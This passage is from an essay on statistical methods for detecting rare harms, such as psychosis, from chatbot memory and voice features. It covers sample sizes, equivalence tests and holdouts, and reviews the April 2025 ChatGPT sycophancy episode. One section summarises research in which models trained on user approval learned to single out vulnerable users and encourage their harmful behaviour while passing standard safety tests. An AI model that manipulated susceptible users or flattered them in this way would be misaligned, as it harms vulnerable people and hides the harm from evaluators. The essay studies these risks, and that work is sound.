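Most of the serious cases in the clinical records involved people who were already ill or becoming ill. Trials tend to have few such people, partly by design. Phang and colleagues believe people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, so they recruited volunteers willing to fill in a daily questionnaire instead of experimenting on ordinary ChatGPT users. Before assigning anyone to a group, Kirk and colleagues removed people who failed attention and engagement checks. Someone who hasn't slept for three days would probably fail such a check or never sign up.

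The memory trial also protected the people it included. Every conversation had a button for reporting harm, which would end the session and alert the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems. Each week they received educational material related to the topics they had discussed, and at the end they got a long debriefing about relationships with AI. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the trial measured the effect of a warm AI together with weekly advice, which users at home don't get.

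A larger trial with the same kind of participants would not solve this problem. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 5% of users are vulnerable, and that memory doubles their 1% yearly risk of a crisis but leaves everyone else's 0.1% risk unchanged. Across all users, memory raises the risk from 0.145% to 0.195%, a risk ratio of about 1.34. In a trial without any vulnerable people, the risk is 0.1% with or without memory, so the risk ratio is 1 regardless of the trial's size.

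If vulnerable people are underrepresented in a trial, researchers can weight them more heavily, provided that they measured vulnerability well at the start and included enough vulnerable people to get meaningful results. The voice trial illustrates the difficulty. In the first version of the analysis, people who began with high dependence and problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. This is weak evidence that voice helps vulnerable people, because it is one of many subgroup results, it relies on scores from the end of week 1, and a high score on a dependence questionnaire isn't the same as a history of psychosis.

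It would be hard to justify randomly assigning a warm chatbot with a long memory to people with a psychotic illness. A trial that removes memory is easier to defend. Researchers could work with a clinic to find patients who already use a chatbot with memory, and randomly offer half of them help with switching the memory off. That would measure the effect of turning memory off, which may differ from the effect of turning it on, since a delusion can persist after the chatbot no longer remembers it.

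## How many users are needed

Even a perfectly randomised trial can be far too small to detect a rare harm. The memory trial had about 1,000 people in each group, which is a lot for a psychology experiment but very few for a harm that affects one person in several thousand.

The number of users needed depends on how common the outcome is without the feature, how large an increase the researchers want to detect, and how often they are willing to be wrong. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, notes that these conventions put more weight on avoiding false alarms than misses. That is debatable for a study of harm, because users may continue to be harmed if the study misses the effect.

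### Where the formula comes from

Suppose each group has n people, and the risk of the outcome is p₁ without the feature and p₂ with it. When the outcome is rare, the observed risk in a group with true risk p has a variance of about p/n. The variances of the two groups add, so the standard error of the difference between the observed risks is about √((p₁ + p₂)/n).

A result is significant at the 5% level if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors away from zero, or 2.80 in total:

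p₂ − p₁ = 2.80 × √((p₁ + p₂)/n)

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

*Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives a longer formula that also works for common outcomes and reduces to this one when both risks are small. For 90% power, *The experimental design of postmortem studies* gives a constant of 10.507 instead of 7.849, so the study needs about a third more people.

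The size of the effect makes a much bigger difference. Halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*.

### Detecting new cases of psychosis

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 first-time cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 person-years, with a 95% interval from 22.0 to 31.7. The table rounds this to 27 and assumes that researchers follow everyone for a year. For comparison, it also shows a marker that appears in 0.15% of users in a week, which is OpenAI's estimate for possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

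| Increase to detect | Users per group: new psychotic disorder over a year | Users per group: marker at 0.15% over a week |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 87,000 | 16,000 |
| 20% | 1.6 million | 290,000 |
| 10% | 6.1 million | 1.1 million |

Studying the attachment marker requires fewer than a fifth as many people and takes a week instead of a year. But a rise in attachment may not lead to any illness, so studying the marker alone may not show whether illness increases.

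For the largest companies, the main obstacle is finding out which users received a diagnosis. They have enough users, since two groups of 1.6 million together make up less than 0.4% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. But if only one user in ten agreed to let researchers see their health records, even a study designed to detect a doubling of the diagnosis rate would have to invite about 870,000 people per group.

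The base rate is also uncertain. The individual estimates in the review by Jongsma and colleagues ranged from 6.3 per 100,000 person-years in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in a study from the United States. Detecting a doubling would take about 374,000 people per group at the lowest rate and 26,000 at the highest. Some of this variation reflects real differences between populations. In one study across several countries, the rate was 44.2 among people aged 18 to 24 and 5.5 among those aged 60 to 64, so a product popular with students is likely to have more cases among its users than one popular with pensioners.

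But some of the variation in rates comes from how researchers count cases. For psychotic disorders other than those linked to mood, the pooled rate was 90.9 in studies based on population registers and 17.4 in studies that counted people arriving at a service for the first time. A company should therefore measure the base rate among its own users, with the same method it will use in the study.

Counting first diagnoses also leaves out much of the harm that doctors have reported. In most of the Vanderbilt cases, the raters thought a chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and the count would not include a relapse in someone already ill. Relapses are much more common among people with a psychotic illness than new cases are in the general population, so a study of relapse could be far smaller.

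### When nobody falls ill

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing, but not psychosis. Even if a psychiatrist had examined all 2,028 people who signed up for their four-week trial and found no new psychotic disorder, the result would have offered little reassurance.

When there are no cases among n people, the 95% upper limit for the risk is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If each person has a risk p, the chance that none of n people has the outcome is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. Finding no cases among 2,028 people therefore excludes only risks above about 1 in 680.

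The trial also followed its 2,028 participants for only four weeks. That is about 156 person-years, in which we would expect 0.04 new cases at the ordinary base rate. The upper limit of 1 in 680 is about 70 times the base rate. Even if the chatbot had multiplied everyone's risk by ten, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance of no cases.

When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many people they followed, and for how long. A button for reporting harm is a much weaker way to detect psychosis than an examination, because people having a delusional episode often don't recognise it.

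A larger study has a different problem, because some people will fall ill even if the product is harmless. Finding no cases would exclude a doubling of the base rate only if the study covered about 5,600 person-years. But 1.5 cases would be expected in that time at the base rate, so the study would have only about a 22% chance of finding none even if the product were harmless.

This is why a safety study normally needs a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned to include 1,250 treated patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the risk below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected a few cases, so they added patients who had not received the drug.

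Drug safety researchers also compare the number of cases they observe with the number they would expect. Among a million people using memory for a year, about 270 should develop a psychotic disorder even if memory has no effect, so 270 diagnoses would not suggest that memory causes harm. If the company received only 40 reports, that would not show memory is safe, because some cases may go unreported. To allow for this, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating the calculation with the observed number multiplied by up to ten. Here, that would turn 40 cases into as many as 400, well above the expected 270.

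### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean safe

Suppose a company gives memory to 20,000 randomly chosen users and withholds it from another 20,000. After a year, 5 people in the memory group and 6 in the other group have developed a psychotic disorder. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.25 to 2.7, so the result is compatible with memory nearly tripling the risk.

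A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one, and Gan explains that we can't tell which from statistical evidence alone. Calculating the study's power afterwards from the observed effect doesn't help, because it mostly repeats the information already in the p-value.

To show that a harm is small, researchers need an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as some margin and checks whether the data rule that out. An ordinary test starts instead from the assumption that the feature has no effect. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, only an equivalence test, or an equivalent method based on intervals, can support a claim that an effect is negligible.

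For instance, a company might want to show that memory raises the risk of psychosis by less than 20%. It would need the upper end of the 95% interval to be below a risk ratio of 1.2. If memory truly has no effect, both groups have the same risk p, and the margin is 0.2p. The number of people needed for an 80% chance of success is

n = 7.85 × 2p / (0.2p)² = 15.7 / (0.04 × 0.00027) ≈ 1.45 million

The company needs roughly 1.5 million users in each group for a year. It might then find 412 cases among users with memory and 401 among those without. The risk ratio would be 1.03, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.18, so the company could reasonably say that it had excluded a 20% rise, but not that memory was harmless.

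The standard version of the test also excludes an effect in the other direction. It uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is equivalent to checking that a 90% confidence interval lies between the two margins. Excluding both a 20% rise and a 20% fall would take about 1.6 million people per group. The one-sided version makes more sense for a safety question, because the concern is whether psychosis rises.

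### Who should set the margin?

A company could make almost any product pass by choosing a wide enough margin, so it has to justify the margin and fix it before seeing the data. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) adds that the margin should be based on the intended use and be in the same units as the quantity being compared.

If researchers work out the margin from the results instead, they can say only which effects they have excluded. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI graders, reports the smallest margin that each of its null results would have passed, but does not claim that these bounds show equivalence. It also notes that the bounds don't limit how much smaller effects could slowly add up over repeated rounds, which would be a concern with memory too.

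*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), had 992 people discuss their relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had summaries of earlier conversations for one randomly assigned group, survey answers for another, and neither for the rest. The researchers planned for 380 people per group in order to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, but only about 330 per group finished.

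The memory group felt barely closer to the model than the control group did (4.18 against 4.16), and the published figures imply a 90% interval for the difference of about −0.19 to 0.24 points. Whether that interval is within a margin of 0.30 standard deviations depends on which standard deviation is used. The variation between people is roughly 1.7 points, and on that scale the interval reaches only 0.14, well within the margin. But the paper's effect sizes are based on the variation left over after accounting for differences between people, which is less than half as large. On that scale the interval reaches about 0.31, just outside the margin.

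For a rare, serious outcome, I think the margin should be expressed as a number of people. If all of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had the pooled base rate, a 20% rise would mean about 49,000 extra people developing a psychotic disorder each year. This figure is only illustrative because the users' true base rate is unknown, but few people would call 49,000 cases negligible. Ruling out a 5% rise would limit the extra cases to about 12,000 a year, but would require 23 million users per group.

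The company shouldn't choose the margin alone, since it benefits from a wide one. A regulator could set it after hearing from psychiatrists, people who have had psychosis and users who benefit from memory. A margin of zero isn't sensible, because no study of any size could meet it. A small company may be unable to meet even a 20% margin, in which case it should say that the risk is unknown.

An outsider should also check that the study is large enough to meet its own margin. The methoxyflurane study set a limit of 1.05 for a ratio. Its planned sample of 1,250 treated patients and 10,000 others was meant to provide 80% power, assuming that 0.5% of untreated patients had liver problems. At that rate, we'd expect only about six cases among the treated patients. If the ratio refers to the risk of liver problems, six cases could not exclude a 5% increase.

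### When only a few people are susceptible

All these calculations assume that a feature raises everyone's risk by the same proportion. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave good reason to doubt this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models to win approval from simulated users, played by a second model that gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

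In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who were tempted by things like drugs or violence. Users whom the researchers called "gameable" rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, but the result held without that hint.

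The model treated the two kinds of user differently because doing so got the most approval, not because it was trained to find vulnerable people. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but made little difference to the harmful behaviour.

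Williams and colleagues studied no real users, and their models were small even for 2024. Their study shows that this training method can produce targeting, but not that any commercial assistant targets users. Williams and colleagues also suggest that users could accidentally teach a model to behave harmfully towards people with their own profile, for instance through the model's memory.

Later trials with real people haven't settled the question. Kirk and colleagues fixed the warmth of each participant's model, so it could not learn whom to target. In the DeepMind memory trial, researchers instructed the model to use what people had said about themselves but not to speculate about other traits. A model that adapts to its users' approval over months could behave differently from the models in either trial.

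*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) addresses the objection that detailed user profiles give a model more power to manipulate. It argues that making everyone use a model built for the majority's preferences is also a form of manipulation, and that safeguards and user control can manage the risks of personalisation. Even if that is right, an average over all users is a poor way to check whether the safeguards work for the few people most at risk, and somebody has to check.

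To see how poor, suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and account for 10% of new psychotic disorders even without memory. Their yearly risk is then 135 per 100,000, five times the average. Memory doubles their risk and has no effect on anyone else. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Risk without memory, per 100,000 | Risk with memory, per 100,000 | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 27 | 29.7 | 6.1 million |
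| Susceptible users only | 135 | 270 | 17,400 |

The test among susceptible users needs 350 times fewer people. A study of 1.6 million users per group, which could detect a 20% rise, would probably miss this harm. An equivalence test with a 20% margin would be even more misleading. With enough users, the company would pass it and correctly report that memory raised the overall risk by less than 20%, even though the risk for susceptible users had doubled.

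The average can also completely hide harm to a few users if others benefit. In the illustration, if memory cut everyone else's risk by 11%, the overall risk would stay at 27 per 100,000, and no sample would be large enough to reveal a change in the average. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, urge drug safety teams to ask whether an effect differs between groups of patients, since an average can hide important differences.

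A company would first have to find the susceptible people. If they make up 2% of users, it would have to screen about 870,000 users per group to find 17,400 of them, even with a perfect questionnaire. If the questionnaire caught 60% of susceptible people and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, only one in five flagged users would be susceptible. The company would then need about 133,000 flagged users per group, which would mean screening 2.2 million. That is still far fewer than the 6.1 million needed without a questionnaire, so even a mediocre one would be worth using.

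### When the records are wrong

The calculations so far also assume that researchers know exactly who fell ill. If health records miss half the cases in both groups but include no false ones, the risk ratio stays the same, but the study needs twice as many people.

False cases are a bigger problem. Suppose one healthy person in 1,000 is wrongly recorded as having a new psychotic disorder. Every 100,000 people would then include about 100 false cases in addition to the 27 real ones. If memory doubles the true risk, the recorded numbers are 127 without memory and 154 with it. The doubling appears as a 21% rise, which takes about 300,000 people per group to detect instead of 87,000. Hammad and colleagues explain that random errors that are equally common in both groups usually make a real association look weaker. Such errors are a particular risk in safety research because researchers often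 define harms less precisely than benefits.

The same thing can happen with markers. If half of the 0.15% of users with apparent signs of attachment were false alarms, a 20% rise in real cases would raise the number of flagged users by only 10%, so the study would need 1.1 million people per group instead of 290,000.

Errors that differ between the groups are worse, because they can create an effect where there is none. A model that remembers a user's earlier talk of being followed may be quicker to suggest seeing a doctor. Suppose that, as a result, 70% of people who develop psychosis in the memory group are diagnosed, compared with 60% in the other group. The recorded risk ratio would be 1.17, although memory had made nobody ill and had helped some people get treatment. A study with 6.1 million people per group would find a statistically significant harm about 19 times out of 20.

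Small biases are more likely to produce false findings when the sample is very large. With 100 million users in each group, a company could detect a relative rise of about 1% in a marker with a base rate of 0.15%. A slight difference in how a classifier labels the two groups' conversations could easily produce a rise of that size.

### Checking the results every week

If memory is harming people, a company shouldn't wait a year to find out. But an ordinary significance test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the company looks at the data once. A company that ran the test every week for a year, and stopped at the first significant result, would raise a false alarm about a third of the time.

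Monitoring programmes for new vaccines face the same problem, because they need to spot side effects while people are still being vaccinated. They use sequential tests, which set a higher bar so that repeated checks don't produce too many false alarms. One simple version compares how likely the observed number of cases would be if the feature doubled the risk with how likely it would be if the feature had no effect. If researchers expected μ cases and have seen c, the ratio of the two is

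likelihood ratio = 2ᶜ × e^(−μ)

They raise the alarm if this ratio ever goes above 20. If the feature has no effect, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often they look. For example, 37,000 people followed for a year should produce about 10 new psychotic disorders. The sequential test would raise the alarm at 19 cases because it allows for weekly checks, while a one-sided test planned only for the end of the year would need 16.

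This version requires an expected number of cases. A company that calculated it from Jongsma and colleagues' pooled rate might raise the alarm just because its users were young. In a randomised experiment, the company can estimate the number from the comparison group instead.

Companies that run online experiments also want to stop them early, and with millions of users they may detect effects too small to be worth acting on. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) develops a sequential test for whether an effect is large enough to matter, with separate conclusions for a large harmful effect, a large beneficial effect and practical equivalence.

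Stopping an experiment early because a feature looks safe is risky when the harm is slow, since every weekly check in the first few months could be reassuring, however many users there are. A company could sensibly agree to stop early if it sees evidence of harm, but never because the feature looks safe.

### Two hundred tests

Because harm may be concentrated in a few people, it makes sense to examine many groups. A company might test ten outcomes in each of 20 groups, defined by things like age, country and hours of use, for a total of 200 tests. At the 5% level, about ten of them will be significant on average even if memory has no effect on anyone. Around five will suggest that memory is harmful and five that it is protective, and a company with a commercial interest may be tempted to publicise the protective results.

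The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result has to reach p < 0.00025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but each test needs about 2.6 times as many users. Detecting a doubling of psychosis would take about 225,000 users per group instead of 87,000. If the company can't get more users, the correction will make it miss more real harms.

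The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Without correction, that share can be high. If 10 of the 200 tests concerned real effects and each had 80% power, the company would expect 8 true findings and 9 or 10 false ones.

In their memory trial, Akbulut and colleagues applied this correction to their preregistered outcomes and found no significant effect of memory on closeness, willingness to accept impossible suggestions, self-reported disclosure or regret. Some of the results most relevant to manipulation came from uncorrected exploratory analyses. People whose model had memory accepted more of its plausible suggestions (p = 0.027), and the amount of personal information they revealed grew faster from day to day (p = 0.011).

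Another uncorrected result shows why such findings should be interpreted cautiously. The memory group was less inclined to take the model's advice after the first session (p = 0.003), even though the model had no earlier sessions to remember. The researchers suggest that differences in the models' instructions may explain this.

A company with millions of users can filter out false alarms more easily than a research team with 992 volunteers. It can split its users at random, search for possible harms in one half, and test only those harms in the other half. If the search produced ten false alarms, retesting each at the 5% level would leave an average of 0.5. The company should still choose a few groups in advance, such as people with a history of psychosis, and include enough users from each to detect a harm in the first test.

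## Experiments and staggered launches in a live service

A company with hundreds of millions of users can run experiments large enough to detect fairly rare harms, but it first has to decide what to compare its product with. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Ben Tappin, who studies persuasion by AI, argues that a chatbot's effect on people depends on what they would have done otherwise, so comparing it with a different alternative can turn an apparent benefit into a harm.

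### Compared with what?

Tappin's clearest examples concern loneliness. In one experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. According to Tappin, loneliness fell by about the same amount with the chatbot and the stranger, and didn't fall in the other two groups. The chatbot therefore looks helpful if it replaces YouTube, but not if it replaces a conversation. The researchers excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, but the results held when those people were included.

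A chatbot looks worse when the human comparator is friendlier. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-year students. Each day they texted another student, talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, though students were in a less negative mood after talking to it. Lila Metko's newsletter summary adds that the pairs met in person at the start, so the comparator was more like a new acquaintance than a stranger.

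Therapy chatbots raise the same issue. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms improved more with Therabot, but Tappin points out that waiting for a promised treatment may make people feel worse, which would exaggerate the benefit. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that participants likened Therabot to working with a therapist, but the trial had no group treated by a therapist.

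Comparing different trials makes it hard to isolate the comparator's influence. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found a benefit for depression of 0.53 standard deviations in five studies that compared chatbots with books. The benefit was only 0.19 in three studies with waiting lists, and two studies with conventional care found no significant difference. If waiting lists were the main reason chatbots looked effective, the waiting-list studies should have shown the largest benefit, but the studies probably differed in many other ways. A trial can avoid this problem by including several comparators. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone.

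Experiments that use the same comparison can still reach opposite results. In a week-long experiment that UX Tigers summarises, loneliness fell by 17 points out of 100 among people who talked to an AI companion every day, and by 10 points among people who did nothing special, so more than half of the improvement would apparently have happened anyway. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) also compared daily AI conversations with ordinary life, over 28 days in France, but found that the conversations made people lonelier. The length of the study, the product and the topics of conversation could all explain the difference.

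### The company's question and society's question

A company deciding whether to offer memory needs to compare the same chatbot with memory on and off, while a government worried about chatbots in general needs to compare them with whatever people would otherwise be doing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 in 10,000 people would have a crisis each year without any chatbot, 15 would with a chatbot that has no memory, and 18 would with one that has memory. The chatbot with memory leads to fewer crises than no chatbot, but memory raises the risk by 20% compared with the same chatbot without it. The company can't defend memory by citing the higher crisis rate among people with no chatbot, because it could have offered the chatbot without memory.

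Most product research addresses the company's question of how one version of a product compares with another. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial in which 160 people used one of two versions of the same self-help chatbot, with or without generative AI. Tappin discusses a study that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a non-sycophantic one. In one experiment, the non-sycophantic chatbot was instructed to regard the user as in the wrong. That comparison shows the effect of sycophancy, but not whether the chatbot flatters users more than a sympathetic friend would.

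Telemetry can't show how chatbots affect society overall, because it doesn't record what people would have done instead, such as phoning a friend. Tappin suggests using time-use diaries and repeated short surveys to find out what chatbots are replacing. The answer may change as chatbots spread, since the friend someone would have phoned may be busy with a chatbot too.

### Withholding a feature from a random few

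The most direct way to answer the company's question is a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who don't get the feature. For memory, the company would list the eligible accounts before launch, pick 1% at random and leave memory off for them while everyone else got it. Both groups would receive every later model update. A year later, the company would compare everyone originally in the two groups, including people who had left. The result would be the average effect of offering memory, compared with offering the same service without it.

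This requires the company to track outcomes equally well in both groups. If many people in the holdout switch to a competitor with memory, the two groups will become more alike, and the study will underestimate memory's effect.

A small holdout can still be very informative. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 9 million people, and detecting a 20% rise in new psychotic disorders would take a holdout of about 730,000. That is less than half of what each group would need if the two were equal in size, because the much larger group with memory adds almost no chance variation. The obstacle would again be finding out who became ill.

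tianpan.co's *The Missing Arm* (2026), an engineer's blog post, cites guidance to keep 1% to 2% of users in long-running holdouts. It describes how companies tend to drop the version without AI after the first experiment, and from then on compare only one AI version with another. A company that does this can learn which prompt users prefer without ever learning whether they would be better off without the feature.

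No company seems to have published a long-running random holdout of an AI memory or voice feature, though some may have run one privately. The nearest published study of memory is *MemUse* (2026), in which a chatbot's memory system changed at random between sessions over four months. Users averaged about 47 sessions each. This design works well for judging how naturally a chatbot uses what it remembers, but each person used many versions, so researchers could not attribute a slow harm to any one of them.

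*MEM-STRESS* (2026) kept its groups separate but was small. It gave some participants a stress-management chatbot that remembered measurements from a wearable ring. These participants wrote more about their bodies than people whose chatbot lacked this memory, but used distress and emotion words about as often. In their feedback, some people in the comparison group asked for the memory feature. A company should expect the same from a holdout group, and disappointment about the missing feature could affect how people answer questions about their wellbeing.

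### Inviting people at random

A company that doesn't want to withhold voice can leave it available to everyone and randomly invite half of its users to try it. It then measures how many people in each half take up voice and how many later come to harm. Comparing the two halves gives the effect of the invitation. To estimate the effect of voice itself on the people whom the invitation persuaded, it divides one difference by the other:

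effect of voice = difference in risk / difference in uptake

Suppose that voice doubles the yearly risk of a crisis from 0.1% to 0.2%, and that the invitation raises uptake from 10% to 20%. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

| | Not invited | Invited |
|---|---|---|
| People who use voice | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly risk across the whole group | 0.11% | 0.12% |

Risk differs between the two groups by 0.01 percentage points and uptake by 10 points. Dividing 0.01 by 0.10 gives 0.1 percentage points, the true effect of using voice. But the company has to detect a difference a tenth as large as that effect, so with the invitation it needs 1.8 million people per group. If everyone in one group used voice and nobody in the other did, about 24,000 per group would be enough. If the invitation raised uptake by only 5 points, the company would need about 7 million per group.

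The calculation assumes that the invitation affects people only by getting them to use voice. An email with the line "Feeling lonely tonight?" could break this assumption by making people dwell on their loneliness or type to the chatbot more. The calculation also assumes that the invitation doesn't cause anyone to avoid voice who would otherwise have used it.

A more serious limitation is that the result applies only to people who change their behaviour because of the invitation. It leaves out people in distress who would have talked to the chatbot every night anyway, and they are the most likely to come to harm.

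The French experiment used a demanding version of this design. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers' plan, describes asking half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice, and the other half to carry on as usual. The planned sample of 10,000 people was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations even if a fifth dropped out. Participants reported their own days of use because the researchers never saw the conversations.

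By the end, people assigned to talk to AI were lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the others, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that they nevertheless rated the conversations as pleasant, and gives the final number of participants as 12,365. This is good evidence that assigning people to discuss their personal lives with AI every day can do harm. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because writing about one's problems in a paper diary every day for a month might have the same effect. Fréget and colleagues listed rumination as a possible mechanism in advance, and a third group that wrote about the same topics without AI would have helped to test it.

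### Launching in stages

Companies often launch features gradually for practical reasons. If they switch a feature on for one randomly chosen batch of accounts or regions at a time, they can compare each batch with those still waiting. With only a few regions, even a random order can leave large differences between batches, so analysts usually use difference-in-differences, as Yuan and colleagues did for Replika users.

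Slow harms can make comparisons in a staggered launch misleading. Suppose regions A and B both start with 10 crises per 100,000 people every six months. Region A gets memory in January and region B gets it in July. Memory adds 2 crises per 100,000 people in the first six months after launch and 6 in the next six months.

| | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | 12 | 16 |
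| Region B | 10 | 12 |

The first column correctly shows that memory adds 2 crises. But suppose an analyst uses region A as the comparison for region B's launch. Crises rise by 2 in B and by 4 in A, so the analyst wrongly concludes that memory prevented 2 crises. Region A is a bad comparison because it already has memory and its crises are still rising. Analysts should compare a region only with places that don't yet have the feature, which means the study can measure effects only over the time between the first launch and the last.

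### What happened in April 2025?

ChatGPT's changes in the spring of 2025 show how much can go wrong when a company doesn't plan its launches as an experiment. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

| Date in 2025 | Change to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 27 March | GPT-4o update meant to make it more intuitive and collaborative |
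| 10 April | Memory begins drawing on all past chats for Plus and Pro subscribers |
| 24–25 April | GPT-4o update that proves noticeably more sycophantic |
| 28–29 April | OpenAI reverses that update |
| 8 May | The new memory reaches Plus and Pro subscribers in Europe, switched off by default |
| 3 June | A lighter version of the new memory starts reaching free users |
| 7 June | Paid users get a more expressive voice mode |

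Morrin and colleagues mention the sycophantic update, the new memory and growing use of chatbots as possible reasons why so many of the Human Line Project harms began in mid-2025. A rise after April can't be attributed specifically to the update or to the new memory, and some of the rise may have begun before April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

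The sycophantic update was fully live for only about three days, but that doesn't necessarily make memory the likelier cause. GPT-4o could be sycophantic before and after the update, and a few days of extravagant agreement could have started a delusion that continued for months. The update also changed when GPT-4o saved memories, so the two changes overlapped.

They may also have made each other worse. OpenAI has seen cases where memory increased sycophancy, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. *PersistBench* deliberately tests for sycophancy caused by memory, and the median failure rate across 18 models was 97%.

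To separate the effects of the two changes, OpenAI could have randomly assigned users to four groups: neither change, memory alone, the update alone, or both. Suppose these groups had 20, 22, 24 and 36 crises per 100,000 people, respectively. Memory alone would add 2 crises per 100,000 and the update alone would add 4, but both together would add 16. Comparing March with May could at best show the total rise from 20 to 36.

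Comparing Europe with other regions could recover some of this information. Paying users in Europe did not have the new memory feature in late April, and afterwards had to switch it on themselves. If the GPT-4o update affected Europeans and other users equally, a larger rise in harm outside Europe would suggest that memory contributed. OpenAI could make this comparison with its own data, though differences in press coverage and access to doctors would make the result uncertain. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

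Random assignment makes a comparison fair, but the test can still miss a harm if it measures the wrong outcome. OpenAI ran a randomised A/B test of the April update before launching it. The test relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and the small group of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

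### Taking a feature away

After everyone has a feature, a company can still study its effects by removing it from a random group of users. For example, it could take people who have used memory for at least six months, switch it off for a random subset, and compare the two groups a year later. Like any withdrawal study, this would measure the effect of stopping use rather than the effect of starting it.

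The timing of measurement is especially important here because losing a feature can itself be upsetting. People might be unhappier two weeks after losing a chatbot's memory feature but better off after six months. Researchers who measured only at two weeks would then conclude that memory was good for users.

People who notice that a feature is gone may also demand it back. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, and five days later it announced in its release notes that GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paid users. Users had strong opinions about the change, but there was no comparison group because everybody had lost GPT-4o at about the same time.

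OpenAI has another chance to run an experiment this month, when it withdraws its two older voice modes. It could move a random 90% of the people who use them to GPT-Live and leave the other 10% where they are for six months. Comparing the two groups would show whether GPT-Live is better or worse than the older modes for people who had chosen them, but not whether talking is worse than typing.

### Lessons from Facebook and advertising

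Social media and advertising companies faced similar problems long before chatbots. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. The users' wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, close to the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when they paid people to give up AI assistants. People who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family but also more time watching television alone, which showed what Facebook had been replacing.

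Advertising experiments show how hard it is to detect a small effect on an outcome that varies a lot between people. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Randall Lewis and Justin Rao analysed 25 large experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The typical confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide, because most people buy nothing in a given week and a few spend a lot. The standard deviation of spending was commonly ten times its average.

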